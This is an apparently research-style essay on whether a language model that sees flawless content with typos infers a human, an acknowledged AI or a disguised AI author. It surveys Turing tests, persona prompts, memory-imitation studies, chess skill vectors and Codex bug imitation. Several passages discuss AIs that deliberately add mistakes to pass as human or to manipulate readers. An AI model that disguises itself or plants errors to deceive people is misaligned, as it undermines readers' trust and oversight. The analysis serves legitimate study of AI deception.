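Unlabeled AI text is now a large part of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of the pages that web crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones.

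Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, which probably explains part of the difference. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these aren't a random sample, according to Pew Research Center, which published the analysis.

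If a predictor used the larger figure, 24%, as the share of AI authors and still assumed that 1% of them were disguised, the length at which a human and a disguised AI are equally probable would fall only from 906 faultless steps to about 802. Varying the human error rate changed this length more.

People rarely say that they used AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 of the newspaper articles that the detector had flagged and found that 96.5% of the authors didn't disclose any AI use. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure in only 76. That is about 0.1% of all the papers, including those written without AI, so the disclosure rate among authors who used AI is higher.

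People who don't disclose their use of AI aren't necessarily trying to disguise it. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes expectations of disclosure as ambiguous in most cases, and many people may see no more need to credit an AI than a spell-checker. Most unlabelled AI text also has clean spelling. The example assumed that AIs write 10% of all texts and that disguised AIs write 0.1%. If the newspaper figure held everywhere, that 0.1% would be about one in a hundred unlabelled AI texts. None of these studies measured how many users ask for human-like typos, so the real share could be much higher or lower.

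Users have a growing reason to ask an AI to add typos. Nicole Ellison, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Michigan, told Time that readers used to take a typo as a sign of poor education or a lack of care. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes her as saying that a typo may now signal that the writer cared enough to write the text personally. A student or job applicant might want to give that impression. Others want typos but don't wish to deceive anyone, such as a novelist who needs a letter from a careless character, or researchers who give a model a human persona for a Turing test.

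In all these cases an AI wrote the text, so the first conclusion still holds. But the AI only followed an instruction, so any deceit is the user's. The 82.9% that the example gave to disguised AIs covers these obedient AIs as well as deceptive ones. We can't tell from the typos what share of disguised AIs chose the disguise for their own ends. If one in a hundred did, and such AIs fitted the text equally well, they would account for about 0.8% of the total probability. If half did, they would account for 41%.

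The content might help identify the author. A fake solution that an AI publishes to manipulate its readers must contain a flaw, so a text that passes every check is unlikely to be that kind of fake. The AI could still have written a correct proof to earn trust, as the deceptive Alice in Jermyn's 2022 post could. A proof with unrequested advice about what its readers should do next would deserve more suspicion than one that only answers an exam question.

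### A prompt

A predictor might also conclude that someone constructed the text to get an answer from it. Hubinger and colleagues expect this when a text is unlikely enough, because the training data will probably include examples of people prompting language models. Flawless mathematics with sloppy spelling might arouse this suspicion, which would be correct if a user had typed the text into a model.

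How probable this explanation is depends on what information the predictor has about its own situation. In the earlier example, the disguised AI's prior multiplied by its two likelihoods came to 0.00005. If the predictor relies on how common such texts are in its data, prompts that combine typos with flawless substance would have to make up one in 20,000 of all texts to be as probable as the disguised AI. That seems far too many. But a predictor that can detect that it is in use rather than in training would infer that almost everything it receives is a prompt.

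A prompt easily explains the typos, since users type in a hurry. Whether it also explains the correctness depends on whether it contains the flawless work or only mentions it. Someone can type "here is a perfect four-hundred-page proof" in a few seconds, so that sentence is no evidence that an AI, or anyone else, has written one. If the user pastes in the proof itself, someone or something must have produced it. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point with RSA-2048, a very large number that is hard to factor. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but someone has to find them before a prompt can include them.

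Recognising the prompt doesn't make the output useful either, because the predictor might continue with what the user would have typed next, such as further instructions. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably prevent a model from detecting that it is being prompted. They would prefer a model that detects this and still predicts what would most likely follow if the text were real. They think AI companies will have to solve this problem anyway, because a model that only extends its users' questions is of little use.

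For typos, though, that solution makes a disguised AI a possible author again. A predictor that treats the request as a real document has to infer who would have written a flawless proof full of misspellings. The candidates are the same three authors as before, even though the predictor has already identified the text as coming from a user.

### Fiction and the predictor's own output

Fiction is another possible explanation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious document or an April Fools' joke. A novelist can also give a genius terrible spelling and say that the genius's proof is perfect without writing the proof. Fiction is an especially good explanation when the text conflicts with the predictor's information about the world, for example by claiming that a named person wrote four hundred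 pages in an afternoon.

To rule out fiction, the paper suggests supplying more observations, such as the same post on several different days or detailed technical analysis of it from other sources. A reader can also check the proof. Fiction explains the text without an AI author if the proof is missing or wrong, but it doesn't explain how the writer found a complete and correct proof.

The predictor may also infer that it wrote the text itself. This can easily be true, because language models normally take their own output so far as input for the next step. It is also true when a developer filters the predictor's samples and feeds them back as examples. The filter then explains the typos, so nobody needs to have posed as a human.

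But the predictor is an AI, so an AI is still the author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nothing constrains a predictor that is predicting its own output, because whatever it writes next is correct. They also worry that training or prompting a model on its own output could lead it to predict AIs in general. So even if the predictor attributes the typos to a harmless sampling method, it could end up imitating some other AI, possibly a deceptive one.

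### Which conclusions survive

Under most of the everyday explanations, an AI still wrote the substance, but the reason for thinking it is deceptive is gone. The table takes each explanation in turn and assumes it is true. Where deception "loses its support", the typos are no longer a reason to think the AI is deceptive, though it still could be.

| Explanation | An AI wrote the substance | The AI is deceptive |
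|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Fails | Fails |
| Person who edited, retyped or dictated AI text | Stands | Loses its support |
| Scanning errors or added noise | Stands if the substance is beyond humans | Loses its support |
| AI that a user asked to sound human | Stands | Loses its support |
| Prompt or fiction that only claims to be flawless | Fails | Fails |
| Prompt or fiction that contains the flawless work | Stands | Remains possible |
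| Predictor's own earlier output | Stands | Remains possible |

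## Do machines that imitate humans remain too correct?

The earlier example assumed that disguised AIs often copy human spelling mistakes but not human mistakes of substance. Experiments in which machines imitate people provide some evidence on whether this assumption is realistic.

The evidence is mixed. In memory experiments, language models usually still perform far better than people when told to act human. In conversation, the most convincing imitators had been told to seem ignorant as well as casual. These experiments used lists, stories and short chats, so they are only indirect evidence about a four-hundred-page proof.

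### Turing's wrong sum

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed the game now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds receives the reply 105621.

The correct sum is 105721. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds column gets Turing's answer. According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing is unlikely to have made the mistake by accident, because he wrote elsewhere in his article that a machine could "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

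The 30-second pause alone would have disguised the machine's speed and left its answer correct. The wrong digit also disguises its accuracy, but makes the answer false. Turing had a reason to add the error. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine that never made a mistake would be given away by its accuracy.

The next sample question is a chess position with a checkmate in one move, and the respondent finds it after 15 seconds. Any competent player could do the same, so a correct answer doesn't reveal whether the respondent is a machine. An imitator that followed this example would make mistakes where people make them, in its reasoning as well as its spelling, so it would rarely produce a flawless proof full of typos.

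### Memory that is too good

Psychologists have measured the limits of human memory in detail, so it is easy to check whether an imitator shows the same limits. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, compared online participants with language models on serial recall, a task in which people see a list and repeat it in order. They analysed the answers with a mathematical model of memory and could tell the two groups apart, even when they had instructed the language models to mimic the limits of human working memory.

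Schug and Lake wanted to keep bots out of online research. Researchers used to do this with puzzles that were easy for people and hard for machines, but language models can now solve many of those. Schug and Lake instead looked for a task that machines do too well. *Bot or Human?* (2023) had already tried this with tasks that are relatively easy for language models. Only 6% of people completed its memorisation task, and only 2% completed its computation task.

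*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin et al., 2026) compared 50 people with nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. In the digit span task, participants repeat increasingly long sequences of digits. People averaged 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20.

The researchers then tried two prompts that asked the models to act human. The first told them to simulate a human participant in a psychology experiment, and it didn't change any model's digit span. The second added a reminder that people have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes, and it helped only a few models. In another task, participants had to keep track of who lived in which city as people moved around, and both prompts made GPT-5.4 less like a human. The prompts brought many models consistently closer to people only when the task was to retell a short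 story. The researchers found no evidence that the most advanced models were better at this kind of imitation than weaker ones.

Wang and colleagues compared models with people using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount you would have to move one group's scores to match the other's, here as a share of the possible range. They subtracted it from 1, so a score of 1 means the two groups are identical. For example, if digit span scores can range from 0 to 20 and a model always gets 20, the human scores have to move up by an average of 13.12 digits, or 66% of the range, so the model's likeness to humans is about 0.34. The reminder raised this by 0.55 for one of the Qwen models, to about 0.89. A prompt can therefore be enough to make a model seem forgetful, although most of the time it is not enough.

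One reason may be how developers train these models. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that language models predict upcoming words much better than human readers because they are trained on much more text than people read, and retain more of both their training data and the text they are processing. Training rewards this retention, since anything earlier in a text may help predict the next word.

But a predictor with a perfect memory can still write like someone who forgets. People who hear 15 digits usually make mistakes when they repeat them, so an ideal predictor of a record of their answers would make mistakes as often as they do, even though it had all 15 digits available. The models in the experiment fell well short of this, perhaps partly because developers had also trained them to give correct answers. The results are therefore better evidence about AIs that users ask to sound human than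 about what prediction can achieve in principle.

Writing a long proof tests an author's memory, as remembering a list does. Someone writing four hundred pages may forget that the letter k already meant something else in chapter 2, or may state the same condition in two slightly different ways. An AI that only adds typos wouldn't necessarily add mistakes like these. However, none of the memory experiments used documents that long, and models may also lose track of details over hundreds of pages.

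An AI can also combine an excellent memory with human-like mistakes without being asked to imitate anyone. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models recalled lists almost perfectly but made errors similar to people's when recognising words. These were memory errors rather than typos. For example, the models often accepted a word that fitted the theme of a list but had never been on it.

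### The same score by a different route

A machine that gets the same score as a person may have worked in a different way. In *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, and used them to compare 97 people with 150 runs of three AI agents, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, they found no statistically significant difference between people's and agents' scores.

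They then trained a classifier on how each participant worked, such as the order in which they clicked on pictures or whether they repeated a choice after it had paid off. Given a random person and a random agent, the classifier would rank the person as more human about 88% of the time on those 13 tasks, compared with 50% by guessing. A classifier trained only on the scores would do so 55% of the time.

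Training on human behaviour makes models act more like people. Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million decisions by people in psychology experiments, passed as human in 44% of its runs on three tasks that could easily be put into text. None of the ordinary agents passed in more than 20%. Rmus and colleagues also trained other models to match specific measurements of how people work. These models differed from people by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for Centaur and between 1.07 and 1.65 for the ordinary agents. But the difference rose to 0.66 when the researchers tested such models on a different task from the one used in training. Three of the paper's four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in finding such differences.

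Centaur also shows that predicting people is easier than behaving like them. Musslick (2025) accepts that it predicts human choices accurately, but finds that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices, but when it generates a whole session it builds on its own, so small deviations can accumulate. The same could happen to a language model that imitates a human author for hundreds of pages. Each sentence might be plausible for a person, while the whole document is too consistent, or inconsistent in the wrong ways.

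A finished text contains much less of this evidence than a psychology experiment does. The reader of a proof can't see where its author paused or what they crossed out. A predictor may still learn something from the order of the argument or from false starts the author left in, but most of the differences that Rmus and colleagues measured wouldn't appear in the text.

### What persuades people in a chat

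People trying to spot a machine in conversation pay more attention to style than to knowledge. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators chatted for up to five minutes with either a person or a machine. They judged real people to be human in 67% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, GPT-3.5 in 50%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%.

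Of the reasons interrogators gave for their decisions, 43% were about linguistic style, including spelling, grammar and tone, and only 10% were about knowledge and reasoning. Spelling and grammar mistakes were among the most common reasons for deciding that a witness was human. But interrogators also often identified a witness as an AI because it seemed too informal or seemed to be forcing a personality.

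The researchers ran a harder version the following year. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and had to choose the human. The results cover 1,023 games played by 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Some of the language models got a prompt describing a persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games. Others got only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

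| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual humans. Without it, they picked the same model about half as often. Telling a model to seem human was not enough here or in most of the memory tasks.

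The persona prompt banned full stops at the ends of sentences and apostrophes in words like "don't", and limited most answers to under five words, but it didn't call for misspellings. The 2024 prompt did, with a warning not to overdo them. Comparing the two results can't show whether misspellings help, because the models and the rules of the game also changed, and neither experiment varied only the spelling.

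In the 2025 experiment, style was again the most common kind of reason for a decision, making up 27% of reasons and including remarks such as "they had a typo". The more accurate decisions tended to rest on other things, such as how directly a witness handled questions or whether the witness didn't know something any AI should know. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time.

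These results fit the idea that machines disguise their style better than their knowledge. But they are only correlations, and interrogators who ask about maths may be more careful. Failure can also make a machine seem human. Some people took ELIZA for a human because it was rude or unhelpful, which they didn't expect from an AI.

Interrogators took typos as a sign of a human, which supports the premise that disguised AIs often make them. But these chats were too short to show whether a disguised AI would also be superhumanly correct, for example by proving a famous theorem. The software limited each message to 300 characters, and half of the games in the 2025 experiment had eight messages or fewer.

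### Imitators that get things wrong too

An imitator can also make mistakes of substance, as in Turing's example. Jones and Bergen asked for this in both experiments. In the 2024 prompt, they told the model that it wasn't very knowledgeable, was "pretty bad at math" and was a poor speller. In the 2025 prompt, they told it that it didn't have wide knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend to. In both experiments, the software delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. The most successful disguise in these experiments therefore covered style, speed and knowledge.

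A developer can also limit the information an AI can use, so that it doesn't need to pretend. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the material, writes notes in at most four slots and then answers using only those notes. They chose four because people can typically hold about four chunks of information in working memory. The agent's scores were much closer to people's than those of models given only a prompt. On digit span, likeness to humans rose by 0.61 for one small Qwen model. The benefit was less reliable for questions about a passage of text, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no change on factual questions. A slot can hold a free-form summary, so a capable model may be able to fit most of what it needs into four.

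A company might, for example, build imitators like this to test a teaching program on simulated students before trying it on real ones. Simulated students who remember everything are useless for that. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary models to predict which documents people would remember best, the models predicted that people would answer every question correctly. The models with the most human-like memory made better predictions, but they were still far from perfect. As such simulators improve, more AI text may contain realistic mistakes in its content.

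How common can these more thorough disguises be before the argument fails? In the original example, one in ten texts by either kind of AI was superhumanly correct. Suppose now that some disguised AIs spoil the substance every time, while the rest keep the one-in-ten chance. Write s for the share that leave the substance alone. A disguised and an acknowledged AI are equally probable when

0.001 × 0.1 × s × 0.5 = 0.099 × 0.1 × 0.001

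which gives s ≈ 0.2. A flawless text with typos therefore still points to a disguised AI if more than about one in five of them disguise only the surface. To be more likely than a human, they need to do so in only about one case in 110.

The memory experiments suggest the share is well above one in five when users simply ask a model to sound human. It could be much lower if most users wrote prompts like Jones and Bergen's. But those prompts were for casual chats, and users who want a proof still want it to be correct.

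If a text with typos also contains ordinary human mistakes of substance, the probability that a disguised AI wrote it barely changes. A human starts out 900 times as probable as a disguised AI. Nearly every human text falls short of superhuman correctness, but so do 90% of the disguised AI's texts in the original example, so the mistakes only make the human 1,000 times as probable. The disguised AI's probability stays at about 0.1%.

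Mistakes of substance are good evidence that a writer isn't a disguised AI only if such AIs rarely make them. An AI that makes them deliberately would be harder to find, though it might not choose the ones a person would make. The agent with four slots often got about as many answers right as people did, but it didn't always forget the same things. Like the errors of the kidnapper who misspelled "can", an AI's mistakes may each be believable but unlikely to occur together.

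## Do language models infer authorship from typos and correctness?

The argument assumes that a predictor infers who wrote a text and then writes as that author would. A real language model might do only one of these. It might recognise AI prose but continue it as it would human prose, or it might write worse after a typo without inferring anything about the author.

Experiments on chess and code give fairly good evidence that the quality of a text affects how a model continues it. The evidence on typos is much weaker, partly because a typo can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to authorship.

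### Asking a model who wrote a text

The GPT-3.5 model named Sophia at the top of its article and "an AI writer" at the end, but this happened in a single article. Hubinger and colleagues had set the model to choose the most probable next word every time, which should always give the same output. It did so on the same day, but they got different outputs later, so the model had probably changed.

The possible bias from OpenAI's fine-tuning wouldn't by itself explain why the answer depended on where the question appeared. One could test whether the position or the prose made the difference by putting the same two credit lines on an article written by a person.

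Later experiments mostly test whether a model can recognise its own writing. *AwarenessBench* (2026) gives models pairs of human and AI continuations of the same opening. It treats self-recognition as a test of statistical regularities rather than recall, because a model normally has no memory of earlier conversations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies with conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models had some ability to distinguish their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuning made them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability. Their models picked the answer they rated best, whoever had written it.

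Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models write 2,000 short texts and then guess which of the ten had written each one. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the 10% expected by chance. For longer texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the guesses named models from the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts. In their stated reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these families.

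So quality can affect which author a model names, as the argument requires. The results suggest that models attribute better text to more advanced AIs. But all the authors in this experiment were AIs, so the results don't show that models attribute text to an AI because it is too good for a human to have written.

In one case, GPT-5 dismissed itself as a possible author on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 yet. The mistake is understandable, since developers collect a model's training data before they release it. It matters for the typo argument because a predictor with outdated information about AI may assign a low probability to an AI producing superhumanly correct text. In the original example, that probability was one in ten. If it were one in 10,000 and everything else stayed the same, the predictor would assign superhumanly correct text with typos an 88% probability of coming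 from a human and only a 10% probability of coming from a disguised AI.

A language model may not take typos as a sign of a human writer. Expert human readers treat minor errors as a sign of human writing, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). But in an example from *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a model judged that an AI had written a short book review because it contained "The book were interesting" and "It show", and explained that machines typically make such mistakes. In another example, a model attributed a human's text about quantum physics to an AI because it was technical.

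These are single examples, so they don't show how often models reason this way. Overall, the six models that Ji and colleagues tested were poor at distinguishing human from AI text. Their average F1 scores, which are out of 100 here and penalize both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 52 to 65. They did somewhat better on their own texts, with GPT-4o reaching 71.

The explanations were also unreliable. GPT-4o correctly identified 78 of 100 human texts, but the annotators rejected its explanations for 37 of those 78. The clues in a model's explanation may therefore differ from the ones it used.

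### Recognition without a question

Models explain their guesses badly, so it helps to measure recognition without asking for an answer. G. and Lindsey (2026) did this in *From Simulation to Enaction* using entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's predictions for the next word fragment are. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as more continuations seem plausible.

In one experiment, five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Among the largest models tested, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, equivalent to having 10% to 50% more equally likely options at each step when reading another model's text. Among the smallest models, there was almost no difference.

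Base models, which are trained on raw text but not fine-tuned, didn't show this effect either. In OLMo-3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, and only when the text was in the assistant's part of a chat. After further training on people's preferences between answers, it also appeared elsewhere.

Base models might still be able to infer authorship in other ways, such as distinguishing a teenager from a lawyer, or a person from an AI. The experiment compared a model's own text with other models' text, and there is little reason to expect a base model to treat its own output as special.

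G. and Lindsey also found that what a model reports about authorship can come from a different process than the one that affects its entropy. They asked a model to think of a food, but wrote the beginning of its answer for it, "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model reported that someone else had started its answer. It stopped reporting this when they replaced its stored information about the question with information from a question that asked it to describe haggis. When they made only the part of this change that lay in the directions representing entropy and surprise, the model still reported that someone else had started its answer.

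Asking a model who wrote a text, as in the GPT-3.5 example, therefore might not reveal the inference that shapes its next sentence. A good test of the typo argument needs to measure both the model's answer and that inference.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides the closest evidence on disguise. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, some in its normal voice and some as characters such as a librarian, a pirate or a dragon. In its normal voice, the model gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own ordinary summaries, and almost zero for summaries written by humans. It gave 89% for the summaries it had written as a librarian but only 5% for those it had written as a pirate.

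A change of style was enough to make the model answer that it had not written its own text. But the question was only whether "me" had written the text, so the model might have recognised an AI playing a pirate and still answered no. It also attributed summaries by the base version of Llama to itself, so "me" seems to cover text it could have written as well as text it did write.

Noise had a similar effect when G. made the model choose its words very randomly: the model stopped recognising the text as its own. Such text is much more damaged than text with a few typos, but the result at least suggests that errors of form can hide an AI author from a model. If so, typos would lead the predictor to infer a human author, as the user intended, and the argument for a disguised AI would fail at its first step.

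G. suggests that the model is in effect comparing two likelihoods. When it plays a pirate and judges whether it wrote a text, the best predictor of its answer is how much more likely the text is under the pirate persona than under the normal assistant. This resembles the use of Bayes' rule in the typo argument, except that it compares two characters within one model. The evidence is correlational, and G. doesn't claim to have found the mechanism that would prove the model makes this comparison.

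Models can also recognise human authors to some extent. In *Virtual Comments*, the essayist Gwern remarks that language models are familiar with the well-known writers on the forum LessWrong. Forensic linguists have started using language models to help attribute disputed texts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that these methods perform worse on texts that are short, noisy or partly written by an AI, and recommends always considering AI involvement as an alternative explanation. Typos are a form of noise, so they might make it harder for a model to identify a text's author.

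### How inferred skill changes chess moves

Chess provides the best evidence that a predictor infers something about an author and uses it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models only to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The models were not given the rules or the players' ratings.

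To see whether a model had nevertheless learned to estimate skill, Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time with the larger model, compared with 69.3% with an untrained model of the same design. So some information about skill is easy to extract from the moves, but training made it much more accessible.

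Karvonen then tested whether this estimate affected play. He took the model's average internal activity in games between strong players and subtracted the average for weak players. The difference was a "skill vector" that he could add to the model's activity while it played. The model played against Stockfish, a chess engine, at its weakest setting. In half of the tests, the game started after 20 random moves. The table shows the share of games that the larger model won.

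| Start of game | Model unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The model won far fewer games after random moves, and adding the skill vector reversed about half of that drop. One explanation Karvonen offers is that random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. Adding the vector would then make the model predict moves as if the players were strong.

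The other half of the loss may have a different cause, such as positions unlike any in the training data. The vector might also encode more than skill, such as whether a game looks normal. Still, it barely helped in normal games and helped a lot after random moves, as expected if the random moves had lowered the model's estimate of the players' skill.

A model that plays badly for this reason may still have the information it needs to play well. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies this with Maia-2, a model that receives a player's rating and predicts that player's moves, including mistakes. The paper's hypothesis is that Maia-2 represents concepts such as threatened pieces at every rating, and that the rating changes how it uses them. A predictor that continued a text as a deceptive author would similarly need to represent the truth while writing something else.

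Neither experiment includes anything like a typo. A random chess move is an error of substance, not form, and the models inferred only weaker or stronger players, never a different kind of author. To support the full argument, a model would have to keep playing strong moves while inferring something else about the player from sloppy form.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a similar effect in Codex, a model OpenAI had fine-tuned to write computer code. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a count that was off by one or a single wrong character, than when the prompt was correct. The buggy code in these prompts usually ran without errors but gave wrong answers. The gap between buggy and correct prompts grew with the size of the model, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

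*Inverse Scaling* (2023) interprets this as unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code is likely to precede more buggy code, so a better predictor will imitate this pattern more faithfully. Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts, but they fell further short of what they could do.

The researchers considered whether the bugs had merely confused Codex. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because the model's training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen a common kind of bug, but they didn't test this directly.

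A prompt with a bug can also lead to wrong code even if the model adds no mistakes. For example, if a function should add up the numbers from 1 to 10 but the user's half of it stops at 9, the function will return the wrong total if the model finishes it in the usual way. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found many such failures. On one set of problems, between 41.1% and 54.9% of the models' completions were correct when the first half was sound, but only 0.5% to 3.1% were correct when it contained a potential bug. In the failures the researchers examined, the model often continued as if the bug weren't there. In others it changed its approach but couldn't work around the bug.

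These failures could occur without the model inferring that the programmer is careless. New mistakes in code that doesn't depend on the original bug would be stronger evidence of that inference. The Codex test comes closer to this because it appears to have used separate examples in the prompt, so the new code didn't build on the faulty code.

Models may also write bugs just because bugs are common. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared buggy and corrected versions of the same code and found that models tended to produce the buggy version, even when the correction had appeared more often in their training data. The researchers suggest that models treat bugs as natural code because programmers make the same mistakes so often.

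The errors in all of these experiments were errors of substance. Unlike a misspelled comment, a wrong character in code can change what the program does. The Codex result therefore supports the general idea that a model matches the quality of the preceding text. If this also held for spelling, a typo would make later mistakes of substance more likely. That would be bad for the user, but the model would be imitating a careless human, not a disguised AI.

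Asking for high quality can also go wrong. On LessWrong, a comment's score depends on readers' votes. In *Virtual Comments*, Gwern describes how one of the people who run the site showed him comments that a base model had written to match a high score. The model often made up strong evidence in these comments, such as personal experience or citations. For example, a simulated Gwern might reply to a new idea by claiming to have tried it over a hundred times without success.

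If the real Gwern had done this, his comment would deserve its votes. The model can predict that a highly rated comment will report good evidence, but it has no evidence to report. Gwern gives no figures for how often this happened, but the example is still a useful warning. The output is false even though the simulated author is an honest human, so false statements in a continuation are not enough to show that a model has inferred a deceptive AI.

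### Typos in the question

Many researchers have added typos to questions and found that language models usually answer them worse. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found few such studies of large language models, but all reported a drop in performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested 18 open models, both base and chat-tuned, with typos generated by the MulTypo program. Scores fell most on tasks that required writing or reasoning, and adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

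The results are mixed on whether larger models handle typos better. The MulTypo tests found clear drops in performance in both small and large models. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to between 1 and 16 word fragments of questions that each model could answer when they had no typos, and found that larger models stayed more accurate. If typos worked like the bugs in the Codex test, they should do more damage to larger models, but neither study reports this.

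There are at least three possible explanations for why a model gives worse answers to questions with typos. The typos may make the question harder to read, they may make the model less certain in general, or the model may infer a careless author and answer as that author would.

The experiments by G. and Lindsey make general uncertainty a realistic possibility. They added a single word fragment to a text and measured how the model's entropy changed. Let H be the entropy before the fragment, S how surprising the fragment was, and ΔH the change in entropy afterwards. Approximately,

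ΔH / H = a × (S − H) / H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the results. A fragment that was more surprising than expected made the next prediction less certain. The value of a was similar in the base model and the chat model. They didn't test misspellings, but a typo is usually a surprising fragment. It could thus make a model less certain about what comes next even if the model inferred nothing about who typed it.

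How a test is scored can also produce a false effect. In one informal test on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, experimenters added typos at rates of up to 16%. At the highest rate, Claude Opus became 9% less accurate, while the smaller Claude Haiku became 22% more accurate. Taken at face value, Haiku's improvement would contradict the idea that sloppy prompts lead to sloppy code.

The improvement came from a flaw in the experimenters' scoring program, not from a change in Haiku's ability. Haiku often wrote several separate blocks of code in one answer, and the program checked only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched to a single block about 20% of the time. When the experimenters checked every block, the improvement disappeared. They had first wondered whether the typos made Haiku try harder, as difficult fonts may do for students, but its answers got shorter and the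 improvement didn't appear on two other sets of questions.

Most of these tests reveal little about whether models infer authorship from typos, because the typos were in a question the model was supposed to answer. A chat model has learned that users and assistants write differently. G. and Lindsey found that chat models had much lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's. A good chat model can read "waht is 17 times 60", work out what the user meant and reply without typos. That shows it is robust to bad spelling, but doesn't show that it would ignore bad spelling in a document it had to continue.

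A base model is the better subject for that reason. It has no fixed assistant character, and it normally treats a prompt as the start of a document. The typo argument applies to chat models mainly when the typos appear in text they treat as their own, such as the beginning of an answer that a developer wrote for them. But as the haggis experiment showed, a chat model may detect that someone else wrote that text.

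### Testing typos and correctness together

None of the experiments above varies a text's spelling and correctness separately. That would require four kinds of text: human-level or superhumanly correct, each with or without typos. "Human-level" here means any text that is less than superhumanly correct. The table shows what an ideal predictor would infer in each case, given the numbers from the original example.

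| Text | Human | Acknowledged AI | Disguised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level, no typos | 83.4% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Human-level, typos | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Superhumanly correct, no typos | 0.005% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Superhumanly correct, typos | 0.7% | 16.4% | 82.9% |

Typos are evidence of a human author if the text's substance is human-level, and of an AI posing as a human if the substance is superhumanly correct. If a model attributes both kinds of text to a human whenever they contain typos, the argument doesn't apply to that model.

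The experiment needs to offer all three authors as options, rather than just "human" or "AI". In the last two rows, the total probability of an AI only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%, and the important change is in how that probability is split between the two kinds of AI. The experiment could measure the probability the model assigns to different notes at the end of the text, such as "written by an AI" or "a human wrote this, but it was later exposed as AI-generated".

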